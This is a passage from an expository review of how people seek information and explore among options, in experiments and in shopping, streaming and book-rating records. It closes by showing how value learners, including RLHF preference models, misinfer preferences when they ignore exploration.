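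People might also have paid for the informative cards because meaningless ones are dull to watch. To keep participants attentive, the researchers occasionally replaced a card with a white X, and participants lost a dollar if they didn't press a key in time. They responded equally well with both sets, so they were still watching the meaningless cards, though they may have found the informative ones more entertaining.

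*The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* replicated the main result with 22 people, who chose the informative set 39% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 15% to 100%, so an average price is a poor predictor of what any one person would pay.

People will also exert effort to get information they cannot use, as Goh, Bennett and colleagues found in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants could learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early if they accepted pain, and they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They were more willing when the expected prize was larger or the two possible prizes were further apart, although neither made the information more useful.

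### Anticipation, uncertainty and curiosity

One explanation is that people enjoy looking forward to a reward. This can explain why they want early news only if they enjoy waiting for a certain reward disproportionately more than waiting for a possible one. Suppose that waiting for a certain win brings 10 units of enjoyment. With a 50% chance of winning, early news brings 10 units half the time and none otherwise, an average of 5. If waiting without the news also brings 5, asking gains nothing. If it brings only 2.5, asking raises the average to 5.

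The same calculation explains why people might avoid bad news. If a loss that is certain causes 10 units of dread and a 50% chance of that loss causes 2.5, finding out whether it will happen doubles the average dread, from 2.5 to 5.

Bennett and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people dislike remaining uncertain. If so, they should want early news about losses as well as gains. People might instead be curious, finding learning rewarding in itself. Choices in the card task can't separate these two accounts because, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, a penalty for each unit of remaining uncertainty predicts the same behaviour as a bonus for each unit removed.

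Their second experiment counts against one version of the uncertainty account. The cards turned over every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, so the wait lasted 6, 18 or 30 seconds. If discomfort built up with every second of uncertainty, early information should have been worth most in the longest wait, where it could prevent the most discomfort. Instead, people chose the informative set more often when the cards turned quickly. The effect was small, and it may have arisen because people value information less when it arrives later.

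People who enjoy anticipating a reward and people who dislike uncertainty should make different choices when they can learn only part of the result. Suppose someone will receive two prizes, one worth between 90 and 110 points and the other between 20 and 80, and can find out the value of one now. Someone who dislikes uncertainty should ask about the second prize, because its value varies more, while someone who enjoys anticipation should ask about the first, because it is larger. People facing such choices generally respond to both a prize's range and its average. *Curiosity or savouring?* also concludes that information seeking depends on both uncertainty and whether the news is about something good or bad. A single motive is therefore unlikely to explain everyone's choices.

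### Information that helps people prepare

People may be able to prepare for an outcome they can't change. Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, built a model on this idea, and *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* tested a simpler version on 227 people. Participants imagined being locked in a room for an hour, after which they might win or lose $1,000. They rated how willing they would be to pay $0, $5 or $100 to learn the result at the start.

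In the model, a person has three options. They can buy the information and plan only if the event is going to happen, plan without knowing, or ignore the matter and enjoy the free time. Let p be the probability of the event, U the benefit of having planned for it, C the effort of planning, and c the cost of the information:

buy the information: p(U − C) − c

plan without knowing: pU − C

ignore it: L

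The value of the information is the first quantity minus the larger of the other two. The researchers illustrate the model with U = 1.5, C = 0.8, c = 0.1 and L = 0.25, which give these results:

| Probability of the event | Buy the information | Plan without knowing | Ignore it | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.03 | −0.65 | 0.25 | −0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
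| 70% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.02 |

A person with these values pays for information only when the event is fairly likely. If the event is improbable, they prefer not to think about it, and if it is almost certain, they can start planning without the information.

The 227 participants generally wanted the information more when the event was more likely, when it was a gain and when the information was cheaper. But the choices were hypothetical, so the $100 price can't be compared with the real cents in Bennett and colleagues' lottery.

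If people want information so they can prepare, it is instrumental, and it looks useless only because the experimenter defined the task narrowly. This explanation is plausible when $1,000 is at stake and people get an hour's notice, but much less plausible for 20 cents and 18 seconds, so planning can't be the only motive.

People may also seek information they cannot use because information is useful so often that they do not check each time. *Counterfactual curiosity*, a review of why people want to know what would have happened had they chosen differently, notes that such knowledge helps when a similar decision comes up again. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, argue more generally that humans and animals value information because it is useful in many ways in nature. Even if the preference arose this way, people can want information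 for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweet food without thinking about calories.

### Choosing not to know

In the planning study, people with more negative affect (a component of anxiety that includes a lack of contentment) were less willing to pay for early information (p < 10⁻⁶), while those with more physical symptoms were more willing. In the fitted model, both differences come from how much people expect to gain from planning, since those who expect little gain have little reason to seek information.

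People also avoid information out of fear, and some decline medical tests for this reason. Neither fear nor a lack of use explains the result in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, where people avoided the less familiar card table when they were very uncertain about both. No card was good or bad news, and the information was useful later. Avoiding information therefore reflects a wish not to know only when people fear the answer. They can also avoid it because they have little use for it or because dealing with it takes effort.

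### Two ways to make information useless

In a bandit task, an experimenter can remove the instrumental value of choosing an unfamiliar option in two ways. One is to give participants only one choice left to make, so they cannot use what they learn from it. The other is to show the payoffs of both options after every choice, as in the experiments on learning noise, so participants get the same information whichever option they choose.

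Suppose a person has three reasons to choose the less familiar machine. They like unfamiliar machines (worth 1 point to them), they are curious about what it will pay (2 points), and in a long game they can use what they learn (5 points). Their total bonus in each condition is:

| Choices left | Only the chosen payoff shown | Both payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 |
| Several | 8 | 1 |

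When people see only the chosen payoff, subtracting the short-horizon value from the long-horizon value gives the instrumental part, 8 − 3 = 5. With one choice left, subtracting the value when both payoffs are shown from the value when only the chosen one is shown gives curiosity, 3 − 1 = 2. The remaining 1 point is present even with one choice left and both payoffs shown. It is not instrumental, and it can't be a wish for information because the person will see both payoffs anyway.

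The evidence on how the horizon affects exploration is fairly consistent. In *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) had people decide whether to approach or avoid a prospect, and people explored more when they expected to encounter it more often. When they didn't know how many encounters remained, they still responded to how often the prospect appeared relative to others. People who liked information regardless of its future use would not show either pattern.

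In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) varied both the horizon and the feedback. Their 163 participants picked apples from two trees. After four instructed picks, three from one tree and one from the other, they had either one free pick or four. In half of the blocks, they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree.

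People chose the less familiar tree more often when they saw only the chosen apple, as expected if they were seeking information. But a longer horizon increased these choices even when people saw both apples (p = 0.003), and the increase was not reliably smaller than in the ordinary blocks (p = 0.072). If people sought only information they could use, the two entries in the right-hand column of the table above should have been equal.

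Nussenbaum and Daw suggest that people learn less from apples they didn't choose. Unchosen apples had, on average, only 77% as much influence on later choices as chosen ones. If so, picking the unfamiliar tree would still teach people more, and doing so would have some instrumental value. In support of this, people who learned better from unchosen apples changed their exploration more between the two kinds of block (p < 0.001).

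This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If people learn three quarters as much from seeing an apple without choosing it as from choosing it, showing both apples should remove most of the reason to pick the unfamiliar tree, and the horizon effect should shrink greatly. Nussenbaum and Daw mention two other possibilities. People may take more risks when they know they will have further chances, or they may follow a simple rule of exploring whenever a game is long. The usual subtraction would count either as directed exploration, although neither involves working out what the information is worth.

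A similar experiment with monkeys tests random exploration. In *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023) trained three macaques to choose between two options that paid up to ten drops of juice. The animals saw four sample payoffs and then made either one choice or four. When they saw only the payoff of the option they chose, expected value influenced their first choice less in four-choice games than in one-choice games (p = 0.016). The number of choices had no detectable effect on this influence when they saw both payoffs (p = 0.66).

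We should expect this if the extra variability helps the animals gather information, and it counts against the idea that long games simply make them careless. It doesn't rule out planning errors, because showing both payoffs also makes planning easier. The first choice no longer affects what the animal will know later, so it only has to compare two expected values. The result also needs replication because the study used only three animals. The macaques showed no directed exploration, since they tended to avoid the uncertain option and neither the horizon nor the feedback reliably changed this.

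### Liking an option because its payoff is uncertain

The version of the Horizon Task with gains and losses shows that a preference for uncertain options can exist alongside exploration. People favoured the less familiar machine more when they were losing points than when they were gaining them. This was true even with one choice left, when they could no longer use what they learned, so the usefulness of information can't explain the difference.

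In the Horizon Task, this preference became stronger as losses got larger. It looks like a taste for risk, but prospect theory, an influential account of how people judge gains and losses, predicts that such a preference should weaken as losses grow. According to the theory, people prefer gambles when they face losses because they become less sensitive to each additional point as an amount grows.

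The earlier explanation, that people expect milder losses than they get, fits better. Suppose a person expects a machine to lose about 30 points per play, with a standard deviation of 16, and payoffs vary around each machine's average with a standard deviation of 8. A Bayesian learner gives a single observed payoff a weight of 0.8 and an average of three a weight of 0.92, and gives the rest of the weight to the expectation:

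| Observed average on both machines | Estimate after one play | Estimate after three plays | Advantage of the less familiar machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −38.0 | −39.2 | 1.2 |
| −60 | −54.0 | −57.7 | 3.7 |

The person chooses the less familiar machine because they think it will lose fewer points. They need not enjoy uncertainty or want to learn anything. A preference that remains when information is useless may therefore come from this belief, in which case better information about typical losses would remove it.

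### What a person wants when they want to know

For a value learner, an instrumental bonus is a means to an end. A diner who tries a new restaurant only to find out whether it is better has no reason to go if a reliable friend can tell them. Someone booking dinners for this diner could ask the friend and spare the diner a disappointing meal. If the value learner recorded the visit as a liking for new restaurants, it would keep sending the diner to new restaurants after there was nothing left to learn, even on the last evening.

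A value learner should treat non-instrumental curiosity as a preference. Suppose a participant in Bennett and colleagues' lottery regularly pays 1 cent for early news but refuses to pay 3. Because they pay only when they win, which happens half the time, early news is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 cents to them. A value learner that counts only money would treat every purchase as an error and raise its estimate of the person's noise. If it then chose for them, it would save the cent and withhold the news they wanted. Similarly, a value learner that assumes more information is always better would make bad choices for someone who prefers not to know a diagnosis.

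Ignoring people's preference for information they cannot use can also distort estimates of their other preferences. *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making* reports that people take more risks when they can get information about the outcome, even though it arrives after they have chosen. An analyst who ignored the appeal of this information would overestimate their tolerance for risk.

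A person who pays for information might not, on reflection, endorse wanting it. *Metacognition of curiosity* finds that people underestimate how strongly useless information will attract them, so what they say in advance can differ from what they later do. Choices alone can't settle whether a value learner should follow the earlier statements or the later behavior. But they can show whether a person wants information only to choose better, because such a person should stop paying for it once no choice remains.

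## Does exploration show up in shopping, food and music choices?

In the laboratory, experimenters control what participants know about each option and how many choices they have left. Loyalty-card and streaming records show only what people chose and when, and sometimes how they rated it. Researchers therefore look for patterns that exploration should produce. People who explore should favour an option of uncertain quality over a familiar one that looks equally good. They should try fewer new things as they gain experience, and return to an old favourite when a new option disappoints. What they learn about one option should also affect whether they choose similar ones.

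A new choice is not always exploratory. Buying an unread book by a favourite author is exploitation if that book looks like the best option. A song that appears for the first time in a listening log may be one the listener has known for decades.

### New choices become rarer but don't disappear

In *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions*, Matsui, Fujikawa and colleagues (2025) analysed two years of records from 2.2 million users of Pococha, a live-streaming app in Japan. They counted a viewing as exploration if the user had never watched that streamer before. These made up over 70% of users' viewings in their first two months, then fell to about 40% after roughly six months and stayed there. Among 526,000 users of the music service Last.fm, the share of first-time tracks fell faster and settled near 25%.

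The decline is weak evidence of learning, because everything is new to a newcomer, and their choices will become more familiar even if they learn nothing. Suppose a listener picks songs at random from a collection of 100. The first song is certain to be new, but the 51st has about a 60% chance of being new, and the 201st has a 13% chance.

In *The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify*, Mok, Way and colleagues followed 100,000 paying subscribers in the United States for four years. In their first 10,000 plays, people heard 2,668 different tracks on average, so about 27% of plays were first listens to a track. The number of new tracks kept growing, whereas it would have levelled off if people had picked at random from a fixed set of that many tracks.

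This small, steady amount of new music seems to differ from the diner's best plan, which is to try the new restaurant once and then settle. Music catalogues keep growing, so listeners may always have something to learn. They may also get tired of what they know.

### Getting tired of a favourite

Satiation, where an option becomes less enjoyable the more someone has had of it recently, can look like exploration. Suppose a diner already knows how good two restaurants are. The favourite is worth 60 points, but only 50 if the diner ate there the night before, and the other is always worth 55. Alternating earns an average of 57.5 points a night, more than going to either one every night. An analyst who assumed constant values would see the diner choose the worse restaurant every second night and might call it exploration, although the diner has nothing left to learn. Enjoying variety for its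 own sake has the same effect.

In a review of 268 curves from earlier experiments, summarised in *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), liking typically rose over the first exposures and then fell. According to *Ex2Vec* (2023), the probability of listening to newly released albums on streaming services follows the same pattern, while for classic rock it only falls. Listeners have probably heard much of the classic rock before, so the rise would have happened before the logged listening began.

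The rise makes it harder to separate exploring from exploiting. If people need several plays to find out how much they like a song, the second and third plays are also partly exploratory, but Matsui and colleagues' measure counts every repeat as exploitation.

What people choose next helps to separate these motives. A bored listener can return to an old favourite they haven't heard for a while, but exploration is useful only if they are unsure about the option they choose. A listener whose tastes have changed should abandon older music for good. Mok and colleagues argue that listeners keep returning to earlier discoveries, and that the discovery curves would be steeper if new tracks replaced old ones. Changing tastes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the new music people try.

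*Familiarizing with Music* (2025) links a survey to listening logs and finds that people who report more interest in unfamiliar music discover more of it. Their discoveries are therefore at least partly deliberate, but the survey doesn't show whether they want future favourites or simply enjoy hearing something new.

### Long runs of the same brand

Supermarket purchases allow a stronger test, because people buy the same product many times. The possible reasons for switching brands make different predictions about what happens as a run of identical purchases gets longer:

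| Reason for switching | Chance of switching as the run gets longer |
|---|---|
| Satiation | Rises, because the product becomes less appealing |
| Checking on alternatives that may have changed | Rises, because the shopper's knowledge of them gets older |
| Learning about products that stay the same | Falls, because shoppers soon drop the ones they dislike |
| Coming to prefer whatever one has chosen | Falls, because each purchase strengthens the preference |
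| A brief discount or an empty shelf | Falls, because shoppers soon return to their usual product |

Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues at University College London looked for exploration in the purchases of more than 280,000 customers of the British supermarket chain Tesco. Love told Bainbridge in *When people are willing to try new products* that they chose six categories in which people buy often and the competing brands are obvious: beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, detergent and yogurt. They included only customers with at least 50 purchases in a category. Their model predicted whether a customer would switch products based solely on how many times in a row they had bought the same one.

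The more times in a row shoppers had bought the same brand, the less likely they were to switch. Only about 10% became more likely to switch. Neither satiation nor growing uncertainty about the alternatives can therefore be the main reason most of these shoppers change brands. Boredom may still matter more for songs than for detergent.

The researchers' explanation, which they call coherency maximisation, is that people adjust their preferences to match their choices. In Love's example, someone who drives a BMW becomes "a BMW person". *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* reports a simulation in which this process produced strong preferences even though the simulated chooser got no feedback on how good the options were.

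Ordinary learning predicts the same decline. Suppose half of the brands a shopper tries suit them. At each purchase, they have a 10% chance of leaving a brand that suits them and a 50% chance of leaving one that doesn't. The average chance of switching starts at 30% but falls to 12% after five repeat purchases, even though the shopper's liking for each brand stays the same, because almost all runs that last that long are of brands that suit them.

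Love contrasts the supermarket result with laboratory studies in which people become more likely to explore the longer they have stayed with one option. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Rechecking the other options makes sense when payoffs drift, as in the restless bandit, but a shopper who has found a good detergent has little reason to keep testing other brands.

However, Love also found that the overall rate of switching was the same in the first two and a half years as in the last two and a half. If shoppers were only learning about a fixed set of products, they should have switched less over time. New products could have kept them learning, but a model that uses only the length of the current run can't test this.

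*New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017) reports that researchers sent coupons to thousands of people, and those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use one to try a new product. This shows that recent switching helps predict who will try something new. It is weaker evidence about why, since recent switchers include many people who switch all the time and might have used the coupon anyway.

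### Empty shelves, discounts and shared baskets

The supermarket model left out price, and Love suggests that people may start exploring because their usual product isn't on the shelf. *Farmer decision making for hybrid maize seed purchases* reports a large effect of this kind in an experiment with farmers buying seed. In the control group, 98% of the farmers who found their planned seed available bought it, and over 90% of the whole group chose a seed they had grown before. When the researchers made the planned seed unavailable, only 52% chose a seed they had grown before.

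Nearly half of the farmers who couldn't get their planned seed bought one that was new to them, although they hadn't come to the shop to experiment. They may still have learned from it. An analyst who saw only the purchases would record a lot of exploration and might conclude that the farmers were seeking information.

Discounts had a smaller effect. Discounted seeds made up between 7% and 8% of the available products in both groups. Farmers in the control group chose one 7.7% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random, while those who couldn't get their planned seed chose one 11.1% of the time. Discounts evidently attract people more when they can't get what they planned to buy.

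Temporary disruptions, such as discounts and stock shortages, can also look like coherency maximisation. A shopper who buys a discounted coffee one week and returns to the usual one the next has switched twice. If the analysis counts the return as a switch, switches will cluster together even though the shopper's preferences haven't changed. Riefer and Love (2016), in *Exploratory decision-making in complex environments*, report the same decline in exploration in two laboratory experiments with subjective outcomes, so these disruptions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the supermarket data alone don't rule them out.

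They don't exclude shopping for others either. If one person in a household likes strawberry yogurt and another likes plain, their shared loyalty card will show frequent switching even if neither of them explores.

Supermarket shoppers who were more likely to try new beers were also more likely to try new detergents, which Riefer calls evidence of "exploration personalities". In the laboratory, Anvari and colleagues found almost no agreement between different exploration tasks. Supermarket behaviour may be more consistent because the researchers measured it the same way in every category and had at least 50 purchases to analyse. But a large household would also switch more in every category, so the consistency may partly reflect household size.

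### Estimating what customers expect

Run lengths don't show whether people prefer uncertain options. To find out, researchers need to estimate how good each option seemed to the customer and how unsure the customer was about it.

In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice* (2019), Schulz and colleagues analysed orders from an online food-delivery service and concluded that customers favour restaurants whose quality is uncertain and generalise between similar restaurants. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* (Otto, Devine and colleagues, 2022) describes 1.6 million orders from the delivery company Deliveroo, placed by 195,333 people with 30,552 restaurants. The records include each restaurant's price, average star rating and number of earlier ratings.

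The average rating can stand in for expected quality, and few or conflicting ratings can indicate different kinds of uncertainty. If a restaurant has 400 ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the typical error in its average is only 0.075 stars, but a new customer may still be very unsure whether they will like it. The customer will learn a lot from one meal if the ratings differ because tastes differ, but little if they differ because the kitchen is inconsistent, just as a player learns little from one play of a machine with noisy payoffs.

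The records also cover only two months, with about eight orders per person. A restaurant that appears new in February may be one the customer ordered from every week in January, before the records began.

An analyst also can't measure exploration just by counting how often people pass over the highest-rated restaurant. In a separate analysis, Otto and colleagues examined 53,118 restaurant choices inferred from Yelp reviews, comparing each restaurant with others of the same type in the same neighbourhood. People chose the top-rated restaurant less often when the group's average rating was higher. Otto and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people value options relative to the alternatives, but fixed softmax noise can produce a similar effect. With a noise scale of half a star, a person chooses a 4.5-star restaurant over two 3.5-star alternatives 79% of the time, but over two 4-star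 alternatives only 58% of the time.

### What readers do after a bad book

Gong, Boorman and colleagues (2026), in *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection*, looked for generalisation in about 2.1 million Amazon ratings from 35,478 readers. They used a language model to turn each book's synopsis into a point in a 384-dimensional space, where similar books lie close together. They used the distance between two consecutive books to measure how far a reader had moved.

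Consecutive books were 1.17 units apart on average, compared with 1.30 for random pairs. Readers tended to choose a more distant book after one they had rated poorly, and slightly closer books as they gained experience. Both effects were small. A rating one standard deviation lower was associated with a next book 0.04 standard deviations further away, and the effect of experience was about 0.009. The effects were larger in an experiment in which 250 people each read and rated 15 synopses chosen from a grid of 225, at 0.34 for ratings and 0.20 for experience.

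Readers may choose similar books in a row because one reminds them of another, rather than because they generalise from what they enjoyed. Grocery shoppers also tend to choose similar items one after another, and *Sequential consumer choice as multi-cued retrieval* attributes this to memory, with one item bringing the next to mind. Shuffling the same items within each shopping trip lowered the typical similarity between neighbouring items from 0.25 to 0.08. Reminders don't explain why readers choose less similar books after one they disliked, so that result is better evidence of learning. It still doesn't show whether a disappointed reader tried something unknown or went back to a favourite genre.

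The evidence for directed exploration in the Amazon data is weaker. Readers moved further from their previous book when they chose one with fewer ratings or more varied ones on Goodreads, a book-review website. But obscure books may have unusual subjects, which would put them far from almost any previous book even if readers ignored uncertainty.

Gong and colleagues also compared two models of book choice. One values a book by its similarity to books the reader enjoyed, and the other adds an upper confidence bound bonus for uncertainty. The bonus raised the measure of fit from 0.015 to 0.107, where 0 means no better than chance. However, the researchers didn't know which books each Amazon reader had considered, so they compared every chosen book with an artificial one that had average features.

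This comparison favours the bonus for unfamiliarity. In any cloud of points, the typical distance between two random points is √2 times the typical distance from a point to the centre. If the artificial book is at the centre, it is about 0.92 units from a typical book someone has read, while the book they actually read next is 1.17 units from the last one. The real choice will therefore usually look less familiar than the artificial alternative, and the bonus will improve the predictions whether or not the reader wanted something unfamiliar.

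The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew all 225 options, and the bonus still raised the fit from 0.116 to 0.165. But the model treats a book as uncertain when it is unlike the ones a person has already read, so someone who wants a different kind of story next would also appear to be seeking uncertainty. The experiment supports a preference for unfamiliar books but doesn't show that people choose them for the information.

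### Recommendations change what people try

A streaming service influences which options its customers notice. In an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) finds that better recommendations moved viewing from a few very popular titles to more of the moderately popular ones. People also watched more and relied more on the recommendations. A change in the software therefore caused what would appear in a viewing log as people choosing less famous titles. Someone who accepts a good recommendation may also expect to enjoy it more than anything else on offer, in which case they aren't giving up any enjoyment to learn.

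Recommendations can narrow choices too. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) used data from over 100 million Spotify users to compare self-directed listening with algorithm-driven listening. The algorithm-driven listening was less diverse, according to *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (2021). Researchers can separate the two kinds of listening in the logs, but past recommendations will still have shaped what people search for on their own.

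Matsui and colleagues suggest that supply also influences exploration. On Pococha, the share of viewings that went to new streamers varied by about 10 percentage points between 9 pm and 3 am. It followed the ratio of viewers to streamers with a delay of three hours and a correlation of 0.91. Their suggestion is plausible, since people can watch only streamers who are live, but the correlation adds little support because two smooth daily cycles will almost always match closely at some delay.

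Some of these patterns occur even without recommendations. Participants in the book experiment saw none, but they still chose similar books after a good one and less similar ones after a bad one.

### Nobody records how many choices remain

Unlike laboratory bandit tasks, records of shopping, food and music choices cover years of decisions about things people actually want. They provide fairly clear evidence that people learn from experience and apply what they learn to similar options. They are much weaker evidence about how random those choices are, because a model's noise term also includes the effects of everything the records omit, such as guests, moods, discounts and out-of-stock items.

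In an experiment by Gong and colleagues, people who described themselves as thrill-seeking made noisier choices (p = 0.015). They argue that the noise therefore reflects real exploration. But personality traits can also correlate with noise that serves no purpose, as impulsivity did in the tree-picking task.

Field records also rarely include the horizon, which researchers need to separate random exploration from ordinary noise. Age is a poor substitute for it. Younger people have more years of listening ahead of them, yet in Mok and colleagues' data, new tracks made up 16% of plays among listeners aged 18 to 24, compared with 22% to 26% in the older groups. The difference was especially large for older music, but older listeners may have known many of those songs long before they first played them on Spotify.

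People can predict when some everyday series of choices will end. Parents, for example, stop buying diapers when a child reaches a fairly predictable age, so a researcher could estimate how many purchases remain. Lin, Zhang and Hauser studied almost 3,400 diaper purchases by 262 households, PsyPost reports, to test whether shoppers follow a simple rule of scoring each brand and buying the one with the highest score. To look for exploration, a researcher could compare parents who are equally new to the available brands but whose children differ in age. Comparing the same parents early and late would not be enough, because they learn about the brands along the way. If the parents of younger children chose less consistently between brands they knew equally well, the result would closely parallel the Horizon Task in a supermarket setting.

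## How would a value learner misread a person who explores?

Shopping and streaming records rarely show how many choices a person has left, but companies and researchers still use them to infer what people like. The simplest value learner assumes that people already know what each option is worth to them and that they choose with fixed softmax noise. If someone chooses A over B with probability p, it works backwards to the values:

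inferred V(A) − V(B) = τ × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and τ is the noise scale the learner assumes. If τ is 8 points, the learner infers that a person who picks A half the time values both options equally, and that one who picks A 73% of the time values it 8 points more than the other option.

AI developers use the same rule when they train language models on people's comparisons of two answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat the noise parameter as fixed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to choose the best option but does not itself model learning or exploration.

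Suppose the person actually has an information bonus of b and a noise scale of τ*. The learner's estimate is then

inferred difference = (τ / τ*) × (true difference + bΔI)

where ΔI shows which option is more informative, as in the Horizon Task model. An omitted bonus shifts the estimate, and unnoticed extra noise shrinks it.

### Curiosity that looks like liking

A person values a favourite restaurant at 60 points and expects a new one to be worth 52. Several dinners remain, so information about the new restaurant is worth another 12 points to them. This brings its total to 64, 4 points ahead of the favourite, and with a noise scale of 8 they choose it about 62% of the time. A value learner that uses the same noise scale but omits the information bonus converts this 62% into a 4-point preference for the new restaurant. The person expects the new restaurant to be 8 points worse, so the estimate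 is off by 12 points, the size of the omitted bonus.

On the last evening the bonus disappears, and the person chooses the new restaurant only 27% of the time, but the learner still predicts 62%. Its predictions were perfect until then, so a value learner can predict choices accurately without having found the right values.

A bonus reverses the inferred order only if it is larger than the true difference. If the person expected the new restaurant to be worth 40, the learner would correctly rank it second but would estimate the gap as 8 points instead of 20. Someone who dislikes unfamiliar options causes the opposite error. With a bonus of −5 points, a new restaurant they expect to be 3 points better looks 2 points worse to the learner.

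### Exploration that looks like a weak preference

Suppose a person knows two restaurants equally well and values one of them 8 points more than the other. With one dinner left, their noise scale is 8 and they choose the better restaurant 73% of the time. With several dinners left, their noise scale doubles to 16, roughly the increase estimated with the softmax model in the Horizon Task, and they choose it only 62% of the time. A learner that keeps the noise scale at 8 would infer from the 62% that the difference in value is only 4 points.

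The learner ranks the restaurants correctly but underestimates the difference between them, which matters when it weighs that difference against something else. If the better restaurant requires a longer journey that the person values at −6 points, it is still the better choice by 2 points. The learner would calculate that it is worse by 2 and book the other one.

Someone who expects an option to be 8 points worse and someone who expects it to be 8 points better can therefore both choose it 62% of the time. A learner that uses only how often people choose the option will estimate the difference as 4 points for both.

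### Exploration that looks like carelessness

A learner can try to avoid these errors by estimating the noise from the person's own choices. For some of those choices, it must already know how many points apart the options are in value, because it can infer only the ratio of value to noise from choices alone.

Suppose the options in these choices are always 8 points apart, and the better option is also the more informative one half the time. A person with a noise scale of 8 and an information bonus of 12 picks the better option 92% of the time when it is more informative, but only 38% of the time when it isn't, for an average of 65%. The learner treats the other 35% as mistakes and estimates a noise scale of 12.8. If the long horizon also doubles the person's true noise, the estimate rises to 18.3.

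The learner then watches the person choose between two familiar restaurants, where they have nothing to learn and their noise scale is 8. It considers only two possibilities, that the person values A 8 points more than B or 8 points less, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The person picks A three times in a row:

| Exploration in the earlier choices | Estimated noise scale | Learner's confidence that the person prefers A |
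|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 95% |
| Information bonus of 12 | 12.8 | 87% |
| Information bonus of 12 and doubled noise | 18.3 | 79% |

The learner is too unsure of a quite firm preference. With a long record and no limit on the possible differences in value, it instead overestimates the difference. If the person picks A 73% of the time, a learner with the correct noise scale infers a difference of 8 points, while one that estimates the noise scale at 18.3 infers a difference of 18.3 points.

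### What more data corrects

More data reduces sampling error but not the error from leaving out the information bonus. With 100 first choices like the one between the 60-point favourite and the new restaurant, the learner's 95% interval for the new restaurant's advantage runs from about 0.8 to 7.2 points. With 10,000 choices, it runs from 3.7 to 4.3. The true value is −8, so the extra data only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate.

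*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar split for a learner with a wrong model of beliefs. The belief error adds a separate term to the error in the estimated rewards, alongside the usual term for limited data.

The outcome is better if people stop exploring and the learner keeps watching. Suppose the new restaurant really is worth 52, and the person's bonus stays at 12 for 20 dinners and then disappears. A learner that pools all the choices will reach these estimates:

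| Choices in the pool | Share for the new restaurant | Inferred advantage of the new restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 4.0 |
| 40 | 45% | −1.7 |
| 100 | 34% | −5.3 |
| 1,000 | 28% | −7.7 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their learner infers values from the overall frequency of each choice. Its error comes partly from limited data and partly from the period when the person was still learning. Both parts shrink if the person's estimates approach the true values quickly enough, the noise stays constant and the person keeps choosing every option now and then. A fading information bonus meets these conditions because it has the same effect as a temporary error in the person's estimate.

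Pooling doesn't help if exploratory choices remain a constant share of the data. This can happen when a music service keeps adding new songs, or when a dataset contains only each user's first few choices. If half the choices in the restaurant example are always exploratory, the learner's estimate stays at −1.7 points however many people it observes.

People who stop exploring create another problem that more data can't solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person who is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. This person may soon choose the same restaurant every night. The value learner can then infer that this restaurant is at least as good as the others, but not whether the others are nearly as good or terrible.

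### How much the wrong model costs in simulations

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, tested value learners on simulated choosers whose true values and strategies the researchers knew. Each chooser played a four-option bandit task in which each choice gave 1 point or nothing. The value learner saw the choices but not the payoffs. One version of the learner assumed the chooser's actual strategy, while the other assumed that the chooser already knew the best option and occasionally picked at random, a fixed-noise model of the epsilon-greedy kind.

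The first two columns of figures show how much probability the learner gave to the true payoff chances after five choices, on a logarithmic scale. Zero is what it would have scored without seeing any choices, so a negative score means that watching the person made its estimate worse. The last column comes from a longer task with 50 choices. There the system could replace the chooser's pick with its own, and it always assumed a fully informed chooser:

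| Simulated chooser | Score with the correct model | Score assuming full knowledge | Change in points with the system's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | 0.49 | −0.23 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Uncertainty bonus with softmax noise | 0.03 | −0.30 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −1.50 |

For three of the five choosers, the learner would have done better to ignore the choices than to interpret them with the wrong model. Four of the five also lost points because of its help. The exception was the chooser with an uncertainty bonus and softmax noise, which most resembles the models that fit people well. Its score was the lowest in the table, yet it still gained 1.28 points from the system's help, about half of the 2.43 it gained from a system with the correct model. This may be because the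 chooser makes many noisy choices, and even a crude system can correct some of them.

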